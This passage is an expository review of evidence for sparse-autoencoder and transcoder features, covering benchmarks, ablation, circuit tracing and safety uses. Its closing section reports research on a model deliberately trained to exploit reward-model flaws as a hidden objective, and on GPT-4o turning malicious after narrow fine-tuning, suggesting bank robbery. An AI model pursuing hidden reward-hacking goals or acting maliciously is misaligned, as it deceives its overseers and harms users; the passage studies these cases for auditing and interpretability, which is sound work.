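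Besides explained variance and label accuracy, the comparison included a probing test and a causal editing test called RAVEL. The probing test takes a concept, such as a profession or a programming language, and finds the feature whose average activity differs most between texts with and without that concept. A classifier then has to recognise the concept from that feature alone, and guessing scores 0.5. RAVEL tests whether an edit can change one fact while leaving others the same. For example, a researcher replaces some of the feature values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". If the edit is meant to change only the country, the model should now output Japan as the country Paris is in, but still output French as the language spoken there. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts don't.

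These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma, with an L0 of 160:

| SAE | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Causal editing | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Frozen Decoder | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Frozen Encoder | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.48 |

Korznikov and colleagues write in their summary that the baselines match fully trained SAEs, but the numbers there come from different baselines. The Frozen Decoder scores 0.69 on probing, against 0.72 for trained SAEs. The Soft-Frozen Decoder scores 0.73 on editing, against 0.72, and its explained variance is 0.79, against 0.85. In the abstract, label accuracy is 0.87 for an unnamed baseline, against 0.90, while in the main text it is 0.88 for the Soft-Frozen Decoder.

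No single baseline matches the trained SAE on every test. The Frozen Decoder comes close in probing but is far worse at editing. The Soft-Frozen Decoder does well at editing but is worse at probing than the Frozen Decoder, even though its directions can change slightly during training.

The probing gap also varies between settings. With JumpReLU SAEs, the best baseline was 0.002 behind the trained SAE at layer 12 and 0.077 behind at layer 19.

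### How far a "soft-frozen" direction can move

The strongest results for the baselines in editing, explained variance and labels come from the Soft-Frozen Decoder, so a lot depends on how random that baseline really is. Let s be the starting direction of a feature and t a direction at right angles to it that would be useful to learn. The feature can move to

0.8·s + 0.6·t

which has length 1, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Its cosine similarity with s is 0.8, so it obeys the constraint, and its similarity with t is 0.6. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The feature can therefore learn a good deal about t while remaining "near" its random start, which in this case means within 37 degrees.

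A feature can get slightly closer to t if it starts from a favourable direction. Among 73,728 random directions, the one closest to a given t will usually have a similarity of about 0.09 with it. A feature that starts there can reach a similarity of about 0.67 with t, just below the usual matching cut-off of 0.7.

Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the probability of an arbitrary feature direction lying close enough to at least one starting direction to be matched exactly is less than 10⁻³¹⁵. The partial alignment described above is still possible for every direction.

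The baseline also does not constrain the encoder. A feature's encoder could read the activation exactly along t even if its decoder writes a direction that is only partly t, so the feature could activate on texts as selectively as one in an ordinary SAE. The label describes those texts, so a label accuracy of 0.88 is unsurprising.

The baseline shows that good scores don't require precise directions. A dictionary can work as well as an ordinary one for editing facts even if every direction contains a large random component.

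Korznikov and colleagues chose the limit of 0.8 after watching an ordinary JumpReLU SAE train. After 5% of the training steps, its explained variance was 0.80, compared with 0.86 at the end, although most directions had moved little from their starting points. After 10%, similarities to the starting points were still concentrated near 0.8. They call this lazy training, in which small adjustments to random directions produce most of the SAE's performance.

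Lazy training might also explain some of the disagreement between random seeds. Suppose two SAEs both learn t as far as the constraint allows, one from start s and the other from an unrelated start. The similarity between their features is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, so the pair would fail a matching rule even though both SAEs had learned t. If ordinary features keep part of their random start, longer training should make dictionaries agree more, which is what Paulo and Belrose found.

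### Which half of the SAE a test measures

The other two baselines are a stricter test, but each still trains half of the SAE. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, David Chanin's audit of the standard suite of SAE tests, shows why it matters which half is trained. Chanin damaged a published 16,384-feature SAE for Gemma 2 2B in two ways. In one version, he shuffled the decoder, so that each feature was active on the same texts as before but had another feature's direction. In the other, he gave the whole SAE random weights and adjusted its threshold to keep L0 the same.

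| SAE | Probing, five features | Label accuracy | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Decoder shuffled | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.29 |
| Random weights | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.29 |

Shuffling the decoder left the probing and label scores unchanged because both tests depend only on when features are active. After the shuffle, a feature that activates on legal language could have the decoder direction for commas and still keep its good label.

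In the probing test, the Frozen Decoder scored 0.69, but its encoder was trained on 500 million tokens. The Frozen Encoder is the control that removes learning from the part being tested, and it scored 0.64. Its gain over chance (0.5) is still about 60% of the trained SAE's gain.

Korznikov and colleagues attribute such scores to the number of features. Among tens of thousands of random features, some will correlate with a concept by chance, and the test uses labelled examples to pick the best one. This explanation also fits Chanin's results, in which five features from an entirely random SAE reached 0.74. A probing score of 0.7 is therefore weak evidence that training organised the dictionary around concepts. With five features instead of one, trained SAEs were usually further ahead of the frozen ones, perhaps because their features complement one another better.

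The Frozen Decoder is the more relevant control for the written directions, and it shows that learning clearly matters for them. It left 43% of the variance unexplained, nearly three times as much as the trained SAE. Its editing score was 0.55, close to the score of about 0.5 for an edit that changed nothing, which would never change the intended fact but would always leave the others alone.

The Frozen Decoder's random directions still contained some information about Gemma. Korznikov and colleagues drew them to vary in the same way as Gemma's real activations, so directions in which the activations vary a lot were more likely. With uniformly random directions, explained variance fell from 0.57 to 0.43 and the single-feature probing score fell from 0.69 to 0.67.

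In the other two settings (Llama and layer 19 of Gemma), all the SAEs, trained or frozen, scored between about 0.48 and 0.53 on the editing test. The trained SAEs did hardly better than an edit with no effect, so their near-tie with the baselines gives no information about their features.

### How large a difference has to be

Some gaps between trained and frozen SAEs are so small that chance could produce them. Chanin ran each test five times on the same SAE, changing only the test's random seed, which affects choices such as which examples the test uses. From the spread of these scores, he calculated the smallest difference between two SAEs, each tested once, that is reliable at the 95% level. This minimum is about 3.9 times the standard deviation of the repeated scores.

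| Test | Minimum reliable difference |
|---|---|
| Probing, one feature | 0.035 |
| Probing, five features | 0.012 |
| Label accuracy, 1,000 features | 0.016 |
| Causal editing | 0.004 |

By this standard, the difference between probing scores of 0.69 and 0.72 is too small to interpret from single runs. The Frozen Encoder's deficit of 0.08 is large enough to interpret, as are the deficits of the two fully frozen designs in causal editing.

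The label scores are less reliable because Korznikov and colleagues sampled 200 features per SAE rather than 1,000. When Chanin also sampled 200, the trained SAE's scores had a standard deviation of about 0.01, so a difference would have to be at least about 0.04 to be reliable. The difference between 0.88 and 0.90 is smaller than that.

Chanin's minimum accounts for noise in the test but not for differences between training runs. In editing, the baseline's lead of 0.008 exceeds the minimum, but Korznikov and colleagues report standard deviations of 0.04 to 0.05 for both SAEs. Their data can't show which SAE is better. The data also can't show that the two are equal, because a true difference of a few hundredths could easily go undetected. In their revised paper, they recommend using several seeds where possible and judging each test separately.

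Chanin also tested SAEs saved at many points during training, and scores on two tests fell as training continued when the tests removed 500 SAE features. Spurious correlation removal starts with a classifier trained on misleading data, such as data in which all the doctors are men. It then removes the SAE features most closely related to gender and measures how much of the bias disappears. Targeted probe perturbation removes the features for one profession and checks whether this harms a classifier for that profession more than classifiers for other professions. At the standard setting of ten features for spurious correlation removal, the score fell for two of the four SAEs.

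A test on synthetic data with known features suggests that these measures are unreliable, so their falling scores during training may not mean that SAEs get worse. In that test, spurious correlation removal scored a perfect dictionary below 11 of 35 trained SAEs. Single-feature probing was much more reliable, and its scores had a correlation of 0.70 with how well the SAEs had recovered the true directions.

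Korznikov and colleagues used neither of the two failing measures, but the audit still limits what can be concluded from equal scores. Chanin trained four slightly different versions of a Matryoshka SAE with three seeds each, and only 7 of 34 measures reliably separated the versions. If most measures can't detect moderate differences in quality, equal scores are weak evidence that two SAEs are equally good, or that the trained SAE is any good.

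A larger probing test covers 113 datasets, compared with 5 in the standard test, and can reliably detect differences as small as 0.004 for a single feature. Running frozen baselines on it would show much more clearly how much of a trained SAE's probing score comes from training.

### How well automated labels predict activity

Automated labels are the clearest example of the researcher's interpretation, because SAE training doesn't use them. The usual defence of labels is that they predict when a feature is active, and on average they do. Under the standard test, labels for four published SAEs for Gemma 2, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 had average accuracies between 0.82 and 0.87.

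The averages also barely changed when Chanin had the same 1,000 features labelled and scored five times, with a standard deviation of 0.002. But an average over 1,000 features can stay constant while the descriptions of individual features change. Chanin also could not check the labels against known features, because his synthetic data contain no text to describe.

Features can have good labels without much learning. The frozen baselines produced features with labels such as "words expressing kindness" and "names of sports teams". About 30% of the Frozen Encoder's features had a label accuracy above 0.7. The trained SAE's features averaged 0.90, so training clearly makes features easier to describe. But a researcher looking for good examples will find some in either a frozen or a trained dictionary.

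Label scores may also favour simple features, because a feature that is active on a single word is easier to describe than one that tracks an abstract property of the context. In Heap and colleagues' results, label scores tended to fall in later layers, where the trained models' features covered a wider range of tokens. A random network that mostly yields single-word features could therefore score well because its features are simple, though that simplicity also makes it uninteresting.

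The test sets make labels look more useful than they would be in practice. Korznikov and colleagues tested each label on 50 passages that activated the feature and 50 random ones that did not, but most features are active on far fewer than half of passages. Suppose a feature is active on one passage in 1,000, and predictions based on its label are correct for 90% of active passages and 90% of inactive ones. Among 100,000 passages, these predictions would correctly identify 90 of the 100 active ones but also wrongly mark 9,990 others as active, so fewer than 1% of the positive predictions would be right.

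A different label could miss a fifth of the active passages but produce no false positives, and it would have the same accuracy of 0.90 on the balanced test. Anyone relying on a label therefore needs to know both error rates, measured on text where the feature is as rare as usual.

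## Interventions and weight analysis inside the model

An automated label can correctly predict when an SAE feature is active even if no later layer responds to that feature. To find out whether the network uses a feature, researchers either change it while the network runs or examine the weights that connect it to the rest of the network.

### Ablation, attribution and steering

Ablation removes a feature's contribution, usually by setting its value to zero. A variant replaces the value with the one the feature has on a different prompt. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, explain this with the prompts "The teacher" and "The teachers". They measure how strongly the model prefers "are" to "is" as the next word, which gives a number m. The effect of a feature on the first prompt is then

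m(with the feature set to its value on "The teachers") − m(with nothing changed).

If the result is large and positive, changing this one feature pushes the model towards the plural verb.

A separate run for every feature would take too long, because dictionaries contain tens of thousands of them. Attribution estimates all the effects together from the slope of m, which is how fast m changes when a feature's value changes slightly:

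estimated effect = slope × (new value − old value).

The estimate goes wrong if the slope isn't constant. Suppose m rises by 1 as a feature's value goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat, and the feature currently has a value of 2. The slope at 2 is zero, so the estimated effect of ablation is zero. But ablation would lower m by 1. Averaging the slope over the path from 2 to 0 gives 0.5, and multiplying that by the change in value, −2, gives the correct effect of −1. Marks and colleagues found that the simple estimate was accurate for most features but too low in the earliest layers, so they averaged the slope over ten points.

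Steering adds a multiple of a feature's direction to the activation, often at strengths the model never produces by itself. For small changes, adding an amount t of a direction d changes the output measure m by about t·(g·d), where g is the gradient of m with respect to the activation. Almost every direction overlaps with g slightly. In Gemma 2 2B, random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02, so by this formula a push along a random direction would need to be about 48 times as strong to have the same effect as a push along g. Real networks don't respond linearly over such distances, but a strong push in almost any direction will change the output somehow. A steering result is therefore weak evidence unless equally strong pushes along random directions have a smaller or different effect.

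Ablation removes only what the SAE has already found in the activation, so it is less likely to produce an unnatural state. But its results also support only limited conclusions. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a change to an activation that makes a model refuse more often. This result doesn't show that the researcher has found the mechanism behind refusal, or that the effect would carry over to new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards).

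### Sparse feature circuits

Marks and colleagues looked for small groups of SAE features that account for a particular behaviour. They trained SAEs throughout Pythia-70M, on the residual stream and on the outputs of its attention layers, which move information between tokens, and its feedforward layers, which process each token separately. They then treated the features as parts of the network, and did the same with an error term containing whatever the SAEs failed to reconstruct. Including the error term meant that the network still computed exactly what Pythia computes.

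One task was to choose the right verb after phrases such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the model has to say "does" rather than "do". Marks and colleagues selected the features and error terms with the largest estimated effects and called them a circuit. To test a circuit, they set everything outside it to its average value and calculated

faithfulness = (m with only the circuit − m with nothing) ÷ (m with the full model − m with nothing).

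A score of 1 means the circuit does as well as the full model, and 0 means it contributes nothing. Averaged over four kinds of sentence, fewer than 100 features and error terms were enough for most of the performance. Circuits built from neurons needed about 1,500 neurons to explain half of the performance. Removing a few parts of a feature circuit also destroyed the model's ability to choose the verb, while hundreds of neurons had to be removed to do the same damage.

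The circuit that Marks and colleagues examined by hand for the athlete sentence was easy to follow. Some features detect whether the subject is singular or plural. Others detect where the clause about the managers begins and ends, and help carry the subject's number past it. Others promote singular or plural verbs. But this circuit had 86 parts and a faithfulness of only 0.21, so most of the behaviour lay outside what they had interpreted.

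The comparison with neurons also needs caution. One error term can contain everything the SAE left out of a whole activation, so it can do far more than one neuron. Marks and colleagues acknowledge this and repeated the test without error terms. Removing those in the residual stream severely disrupted the model, and removing the others did less damage. They also use "neuron" for any individual number in an activation, including numbers that don't come from a nonlinear step and so have no special role. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) argues that neurons can give sparse circuits too.

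### Removing a gender cue from a classifier

In the paper's most practical test, Marks and colleagues trained a classifier on Pythia's activations to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier learned to rely on gender. They wanted to remove this dependence without using any examples of female professors or male nurses.

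They first found a circuit of 67 features that accounted for the classifier's decisions. Someone then looked at the texts on which each feature was active and the words it promoted, and judged 55 of the features irrelevant to a person's profession. Many of these promoted language associated with women, for example. The researchers ablated all 55 and tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses:

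| Classifier | Correct profession | Matches gender | Correct profession, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62% | 87% | 24% |
| 55 features ablated | 89% | 54% | 76% |
| 55 features ablated, then retrained | 93% | 52% | 89% |
| 55 neurons ablated | 76% | 73% | 42% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93% | 49% | 92% |

A classifier that ignores gender should match it 50% of the time, so the ablation removed nearly all the dependence on gender. Ablating neurons instead worked less well, even though the researchers had used the balanced data to pick the neurons most responsible for detecting gender. They couldn't choose neurons by hand because almost none had a recognisable meaning.

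Here, the human descriptions of features predicted what removing the features would do. If the descriptions had been accurate about when a feature is active but not about what it contributes, ablating the 55 features would not have separated gender from profession so well.

However, the researchers removed 55 features at once, so the result shows that the group contained most of the gender information the classifier relied on and little of the information about professions. It doesn't show that each of the 55 is a unit, and another dictionary that kept gender and profession apart might have done equally well. The spurious correlation removal benchmark automates this procedure, and in Chanin's audit it ranked a perfect dictionary below some trained ones. A dictionary can therefore do well at this kind of task without being correct.

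### From SAEs to transcoders

An SAE describes an activation at one point in the network but not what the next layer does with it, which makes it hard to follow a computation from layer to layer. If a researcher trains one SAE before a feedforward layer and another after it, the effect of a feature in the first on a feature in the second depends on which other features are active, because the feedforward layer is nonlinear.

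Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, avoided this problem with transcoders. Where an SAE rebuilds the activation it receives, a transcoder takes in the activation that enters a feedforward layer and predicts the layer's output:

SAE: x → sparse features → approximately x

Transcoder: x → sparse features → approximately layer(x)

The transcoder can therefore replace the layer. Researchers at Anthropic used a cross-layer version in which each feature reads from one layer and contributes to the predicted outputs of that layer and all later ones. They call the result a replacement model because transcoder features replace all the feedforward neurons.

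For each prompt, the researchers add back the transcoder's errors and hold the normalisation factors and attention patterns at the values they had in the original model. Attention patterns determine how much information each token takes from every earlier token. The input to each feature is then a sum of contributions from earlier features, the words of the prompt and the errors. Each earlier feature contributes its value multiplied by a fixed weight. An attribution graph is a diagram of these contributions that shows how information could have reached the output. Most graphs are far too large to read, so the researchers keep only the most influential parts and group similar features by hand.

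### Planning a rhyme

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Anthropic's commercial language model Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a transcoder with 30 million features. In one case they asked the model for a rhyming couplet and supplied the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

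A model that writes one word at a time could simply start the line and look for a rhyme when it gets to the end. The researchers expected to find this, but the attribution graph suggested something else:

1. The word "it" at the end of the first line activates features for words that rhyme with it.
2. On the line break, before the model has written any of the second line, these features activate others for possible last words, including "rabbit" and "habit".
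3. When the model is partway through the line, the "rabbit" features promote features for comparisons, which are usually active before phrases such as "like a". The model writes "like".
4. At the end of the line, the "rabbit" features promote features for saying "rabbit".

Lindsey and colleagues then tested this account on Haiku itself. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, the middle of the line changed to wording that could lead to "habit". When they suppressed both "rabbit" and "habit" and added a "green" feature from another poem, the probability of the last word changed, but only if they intervened at the line break. The same intervention at any other word had no effect. They also injected "rabbit" or "green" into 25 randomly chosen poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. (One line that they list as a success ends with "hare" instead of "rabbit".)

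This is much better evidence than an ordinary steering result. If the intervention had merely been strong enough to disturb the model, it should have had some effect at other words too. The graph also predicted the change in the middle of the line, which is a less obvious consequence than a change in the last word.

The experiment leaves more doubt about the individual features. Lindsey and colleagues usually changed features in groups, so the results support the claim that Haiku represents a planned word at the line break, but they don't show that the transcoder divides this representation correctly. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the transcoder lacked the right features or because the model doesn't always plan. Other interventions required unnaturally high feature values. To make Haiku give a synonym when the prompt asked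 for an antonym, they had to set the synonym features to six times their normal values.

Neuronpedia, a website for exploring SAE features, reports that researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind have worked together to replicate and extend circuit tracing.

### How faithful the replacement model is

After the adjustments for a particular prompt, the replacement model always gives exactly the same output as the original, because the added errors make up every difference. The match is therefore no evidence that the two models work in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues used several other measures:

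| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Same most likely next word as the original, with no errors added back | 50% |
| Reconstruction error, small 18-layer model | 11.5% |
| Reconstruction error, Claude 3.5 Haiku | 21.7% |
| Correlation between a feature's predicted influence on another and the effect of ablating it | 0.72 |
| Cosine similarity between predicted and actual effects, one layer after a change | about 0.8 |

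The 50% figure is for the 18-layer model, on prompts where it predicted the next word correctly but was not very confident. This is a demanding test because a mistake in one layer affects all the later ones. The correlation of 0.72 compares rankings, so it shows that the graphs identify the most important features fairly well, but not that they predict the size of each effect.

The last measure is the most relevant here because it compares how the same change affects the two models. The effects are similar one layer later, but the differences build up from layer to layer, and the predicted size of an effect can become badly wrong. Ameisen and colleagues conclude that their descriptions of circuits may be accurate at a very coarse level but need to become much more faithful.

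Some checks on individual graphs succeed automatically. The researchers intervene over a range of layers and hold the rest of the computation in that range fixed, so the effects on features inside the range have to agree with the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give the most weight to changes in the model's output. They say the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published cases come from these successes.

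Fixed attention patterns are another limitation. Haiku correctly answers "B", for 1945, to a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended. The graph shows that a feature for the text following "(B)" leads to this answer, but not how the model recognised 1945 as correct, because that happens in the attention patterns.

None of these results transfers directly to SAEs. Ameisen and colleagues think the word "feature" suits the units of a transcoder better than the directions of an SAE, because the word describes a role in a computation. A transcoder feature has to help predict a layer's output, whereas an SAE feature only has to help reconstruct an activation. Finding a useful "rabbit" feature in a transcoder doesn't show that an SAE trained on the same layer would contain one.

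Transcoders share some of the weaknesses of SAEs because their training also rewards sparsity. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them, but each feature they found was active on only some. Larger transcoders had more specific features.

A transcoder can even predict a layer's output perfectly on its training data and still compute a different function. Suppose a layer computes the absolute value of its input, but the training data contain only positive numbers. A transcoder that just copies its input would make no errors on that data, but it would be wrong for every negative number. Similarly, a transcoder with one feature per animal could imitate the drawing network from the giraffe argument on the animals in its training data, but fail on a request for a unicorn.

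### Reading a feature's role from the weights

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, work out what a feature does without looking at any texts or asking a language model for labels. In its last step, a language model multiplies the activation by a matrix called the unembedding, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score, or logit. Multiplying an SAE feature's direction by the same matrix shows which tokens the feature promotes:

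token scores = feature direction × unembedding matrix

One feature in Gemma 2 9B, for example, promotes "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice" and "chilled". Liu and Deng call a feature semantic if its ten highest-scoring tokens have similar spellings and embeddings, and its scores are concentrated on a few tokens. "Token-aligned" is a more precise term, since a feature could represent something meaningful without promoting any particular word.

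Comparing an SAE direction with the model's unembedding removes two of the researcher's choices, which texts to use to interpret a feature and how to label it. The unembedding is part of the model and doesn't depend on the SAE's sparsity objective. If an SAE direction lines up with the tokens for "trust", "trusted" and "distrust", there are two fairly independent sources of evidence for it.

About a quarter of the features in the two Gemma models tested passed all three criteria, but this figure depends mainly on the cut-offs. The scores vary smoothly, with no natural gap between passing and failing features. After inspecting examples, Liu and Deng set each cut-off so that half of the features pass it at a layer two thirds of the way through the model. At that layer, an eighth of the features would pass all three criteria if the criteria were unrelated, and half would if they were identical,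 so a quarter is about what one would expect from criteria that partly overlap. With looser cut-offs, about 50% of the features passed, and with stricter ones about 10%. The pattern across layers depended much less on the cut-offs. In Gemma, token-aligned features were most common in the first and last layers at almost every setting.

To test whether these features affect the output, Liu and Deng ablated them in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They ablated each feature on the text that activates it most and measured the change in the logit of the token it promotes most. They repeated this with a control feature that failed all three criteria and was active at the same point in the same text. The token-aligned feature had the larger effect in 88–100% of pairs, depending on the layer. Its median effect was between 0.8 and 7.1, compared with at most 0.13 for the controls. A logit change of 0.8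 changes a token's odds by a factor of about 2.2 relative to any token whose logit stays the same.

The comparison favours the token-aligned features in two ways. First, it measures the change in a token that the token-aligned feature was expected to affect and the control was not. Liu and Deng partly address this by also measuring the change across the whole vocabulary, where the token-aligned features again had far larger effects. Second, under both measures, each control had a direction of about the same length as its partner's but was not matched for how active it was. The researchers chose text where the token-aligned feature was at its peak, while the control only had to be active. Ablation removes a feature's value multiplied by its direction, so part of the difference may come from removing more.

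Features that fail the criteria may still be useful. Liu and Deng also multiplied each feature's direction by the weights that determine where the next attention layer attends. With strict cut-offs, they classified 54% of the features in Gemma 2 9B as specialists that direct nearly all of a token's attention to a few other features. Ablating these specialists changed the attention pattern more than ablating controls in at least 93% of pairs, though the controls had the same weakness as before. In Gemma, features that weren't token-aligned tended to be more involved in attention. A feature with a poor label may therefore still have a definite function in the network that a list of texts or tokens wouldn't reveal.

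Liu and Deng found that the number of attention specialists in Gemma rises and falls every two layers, in step with the model's alternation between two kinds of attention layer. They take this as a sign that SAE features reflect the model's architecture. But the calculation includes the attention weights, so random directions might produce the same pattern. Liu and Deng didn't apply the method to a random dictionary, which would have tested this.

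### What the reconstruction leaves out

All these methods describe only the part of an activation that the SAE or transcoder reconstructs. Marks and colleagues' SAEs left only 1% to 15% of the variance unexplained, but the verb circuits still depended heavily on the error terms in the residual stream.

Wes Gurnee showed in 2024 that SAE errors disrupt GPT-2 small's predictions more than random errors of the same size. When he replaced activations with an SAE's reconstruction, the predictions changed roughly two to four and a half times as much as when he used a random vector at the same distance from the original.

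Suppose, as a simplified example, that activations have 1,000 dimensions and that later layers respond to only ten of them. A random error puts about 1% of its squared length into those ten dimensions. An SAE's error might put half of its squared length there, because the training loss treats all dimensions alike. If the two errors were the same size, both reconstructions would have the same explained variance, but the SAE's would lose far more of what the network uses.

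Larger dictionaries might recover the missing part if it consists of rare features for which the SAE had no room. Joshua Engels, Logan Riggs and Max Tegmark examined this in *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024). A simple linear function of the original activation predicted about half of the error. The other half seemed to contain fewer unlearned features, and SAEs trained on it did worse. Larger SAEs also did poorly on mostly the same pieces of text as smaller ones. This suggests that part of the error doesn't have the form that SAEs assume, though that error might also come from the limits of one-step encoders.

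Ameisen and colleagues also use the term "dark matter" for what their transcoders miss. In one case, they disguised a request for malicious software with misspellings and random capital letters, and Haiku refused it. Nearly everything in the graph for the disguised words was an error term, so they couldn't trace how Haiku had recognised the request as harmful. The average error of 21.7% is therefore a poor guide to any particular prompt, especially an unusual one.

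### Taking the units from the weights

Parameter decomposition divides up the network's weights instead of its activations. Two papers from 2025 developed the approach: *Interpretability in Parameter Space* by Dan Braun, Lucius Bushnaq and colleagues, and *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* by Bushnaq, Braun and Lee Sharkey. The method looks for simple components that add up to the original weights, with only a few needed to process any one input. In the later paper, training removes random amounts of the components that an input supposedly doesn't need and checks that the output stays the same.

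Ablation is part of the training, whereas researchers test the effects of an SAE's features only after the SAE has learned them. This should help with the giraffe problem, because the second half of the drawing network has no giraffe-specific weights for a "giraffe" component to describe.

But the weights alone don't determine the components either. A researcher can split a layer that copies two numbers unchanged into one component that copies the first number and another that copies the second, or into two components that copy the diagonal directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Both pairs add up to exactly the same weights. The preference for using few components can favor one pair, but only if most inputs lie along that pair's directions. The components found therefore again depend on the data and on how the researcher balances simplicity against the number of components.

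Both papers tested the method on small artificial networks with known mechanisms, so their results have the same limits as tests of SAEs on synthetic data.

### Whether a causal effect singles out one dictionary

Two different dictionaries can both pass a causal test. Suppose a model's output rises by 3 for each unit of "red" and by 1 for each unit of "triangle". On a red triangle, a dictionary with separate features attributes 3 to "red" and 1 to "triangle", while a dictionary with a single "red triangle" feature attributes all 4 to that feature. Both account for the whole output, and in both, ablating a feature lowers the output by the amount attributed to it. If later layers respond linearly, every dictionary that reconstructs the activation exactly will pass the test in this way.

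A nonlinear step can make the network treat a combination of features as something in its own right. For example, a neuron might become active only when the amounts of "red" and "triangle" add up to more than 1.5, so that it responds to a red triangle but not to a red square or a blue triangle. To test for this, a researcher has to change colour and shape separately as well as together, because ablating a "red triangle" feature as a whole would have a large effect whether or not such a neuron existed.

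Real examples show the same ambiguity. Ameisen and colleagues used two kinds of transcoder to trace how a model completes "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". With a separate transcoder for each layer, the graph contained a seven-step chain of "Copenhagen" features. The cross-layer version reduced the chain to features in the first layer and left out a loop in which "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features strengthened each other. The cross-layer graph is easier to read, but the researchers point out that its structure differs from the original model's, and that it would be unfaithful if the loop exists in the model.

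Addition is a more encouraging case because researchers have studied it with several methods. When Haiku adds 36 and 59, one group of transcoder features estimates the approximate size of the answer and another computes that 6 plus 9 ends in 5. Suppressing the features for the 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, altering only the last digit. Ameisen and colleagues report that Nikankin and colleagues had found similar rules of thumb by analysing neurons. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that models represent numbers in wave-like patterns, some of which track a number's size and others its remainder after division by 2, 5, 10 or 100.

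Researchers using each of these methods concluded that language models handle approximate size and final digits separately, and two of the methods don't rely on a sparse dictionary. Wimsatt considered this kind of independent agreement good evidence. The researchers disagree about the units of this computation, which could be neurons, waves or entries in a lookup table. Ameisen and colleagues say their features may not be the most economical way to divide up the computation, and that some of the less important ones may be side effects of the wave-like patterns.

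Researchers could still use interventions to choose between dictionaries, by checking which one better predicts the effects of changes nobody has tried. Ameisen and colleagues did something close to this when they compared predicted and actual effects for transcoders of different sizes. Larger transcoders reconstructed the model's activity more accurately, but their predictions of these effects were, if anything, slightly worse.

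## Evidence from behaviour that matters for alignment

Safety researchers use SAE features to look for hidden objectives in a model, to explain why it has started behaving maliciously, and to check whether it behaves well only because it has detected a test. Some of these uses have worked, and in others simpler methods have outperformed SAEs. Neither kind of result directly shows whether the features exist in the model. A feature can be useful without being a unit of the model's computation, and a method built to find one known concept can outperform an SAE that describes the model correctly.

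### An audit for a hidden objective

Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues tested SAEs in a blind audit in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They first taught a language model about supposed flaws in reward models, the networks that score a model's answers during training. One supposed flaw was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit some of these flaws. It also exploited others that it had never been trained to exploit, which suggested that it had learned a general objective of getting high scores from reward models.

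Four teams investigated the model without knowing any of this, and three discovered the objective. Those three could examine the model's weights and training data, and they used methods including SAEs, behavioural tests and searches of the data. The fourth team could only exchange messages with the model and did not discover the objective.

SAEs helped, but the game doesn't show that they were necessary. The successful teams could also search the training data, which described the flaws openly. To measure what an SAE adds, researchers would have to compare teams that differed only in whether they had one. Even a clear advantage would be weak evidence that SAE features are the model's own units, because a feature that is active on text about reward models can lead an auditor to the right documents whether or not later layers use it.

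### The "toxic persona" feature

Fine-tuning is the further training of a finished model on a small set of examples. If the examples contain bad answers on one narrow subject, the model may become malicious on unrelated subjects too, an effect called emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on wrong advice about car maintenance. When they then asked it for quick ways to make money, it suggested robbing a bank.

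They looked for the cause with an SAE of 2.1 million features. They had trained it on the version of GPT-4o that existed before any fine-tuning, so the bad advice could not have influenced the dictionary. Their search had four steps:

1. Measure every feature's average activity on 44 test questions before and after fine-tuning, and keep the 1,000 features whose activity rose most.
2. Add each of these features to the original GPT-4o and count the malicious answers. Adjust the strength for the 40 most effective features so that at most 10% of answers become incoherent, and keep the best ten.
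3. Subtract the ten features from the misaligned models and check whether the malicious answers become rarer.
4. Read the texts on which each feature is most active.

The most effective feature was active on quotes from morally questionable characters and on jailbreak prompts, especially those that have the model play an unscrupulous character. Wang and colleagues called it the "toxic persona" feature. In their main comparison, the change in its activity perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones.

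The steering results in step 2 are weak evidence, because a search that keeps the ten most effective of 1,000 features will always end with effective features. Three other results are stronger, since the researchers didn't select the features for producing them. Subtracting the features made misaligned models less malicious. The toxic persona feature also became more active when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, although the models still gave no malicious answers on the test. Malicious answers appeared when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. Adding the feature to the original GPT-4o made it better at predicting the bad advice, but worse at predicting the good advice in almost every dataset. Fine-tuning on bad advice therefore directly favours strengthening this feature.

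The evidence for a single "persona" is weaker. A direction that mixed cruelty, crime and the speech of fictional villains could have the same effects, just as a "giraffe" direction can combine fifty attributes. Several of the other nine features concern sarcasm and have similar directions. Wang and colleagues also found that models fine-tuned on different data misbehaved in different ways. They could not reproduce any of these patterns by steering with a single feature, so several directions probably contribute to the misbehaviour.

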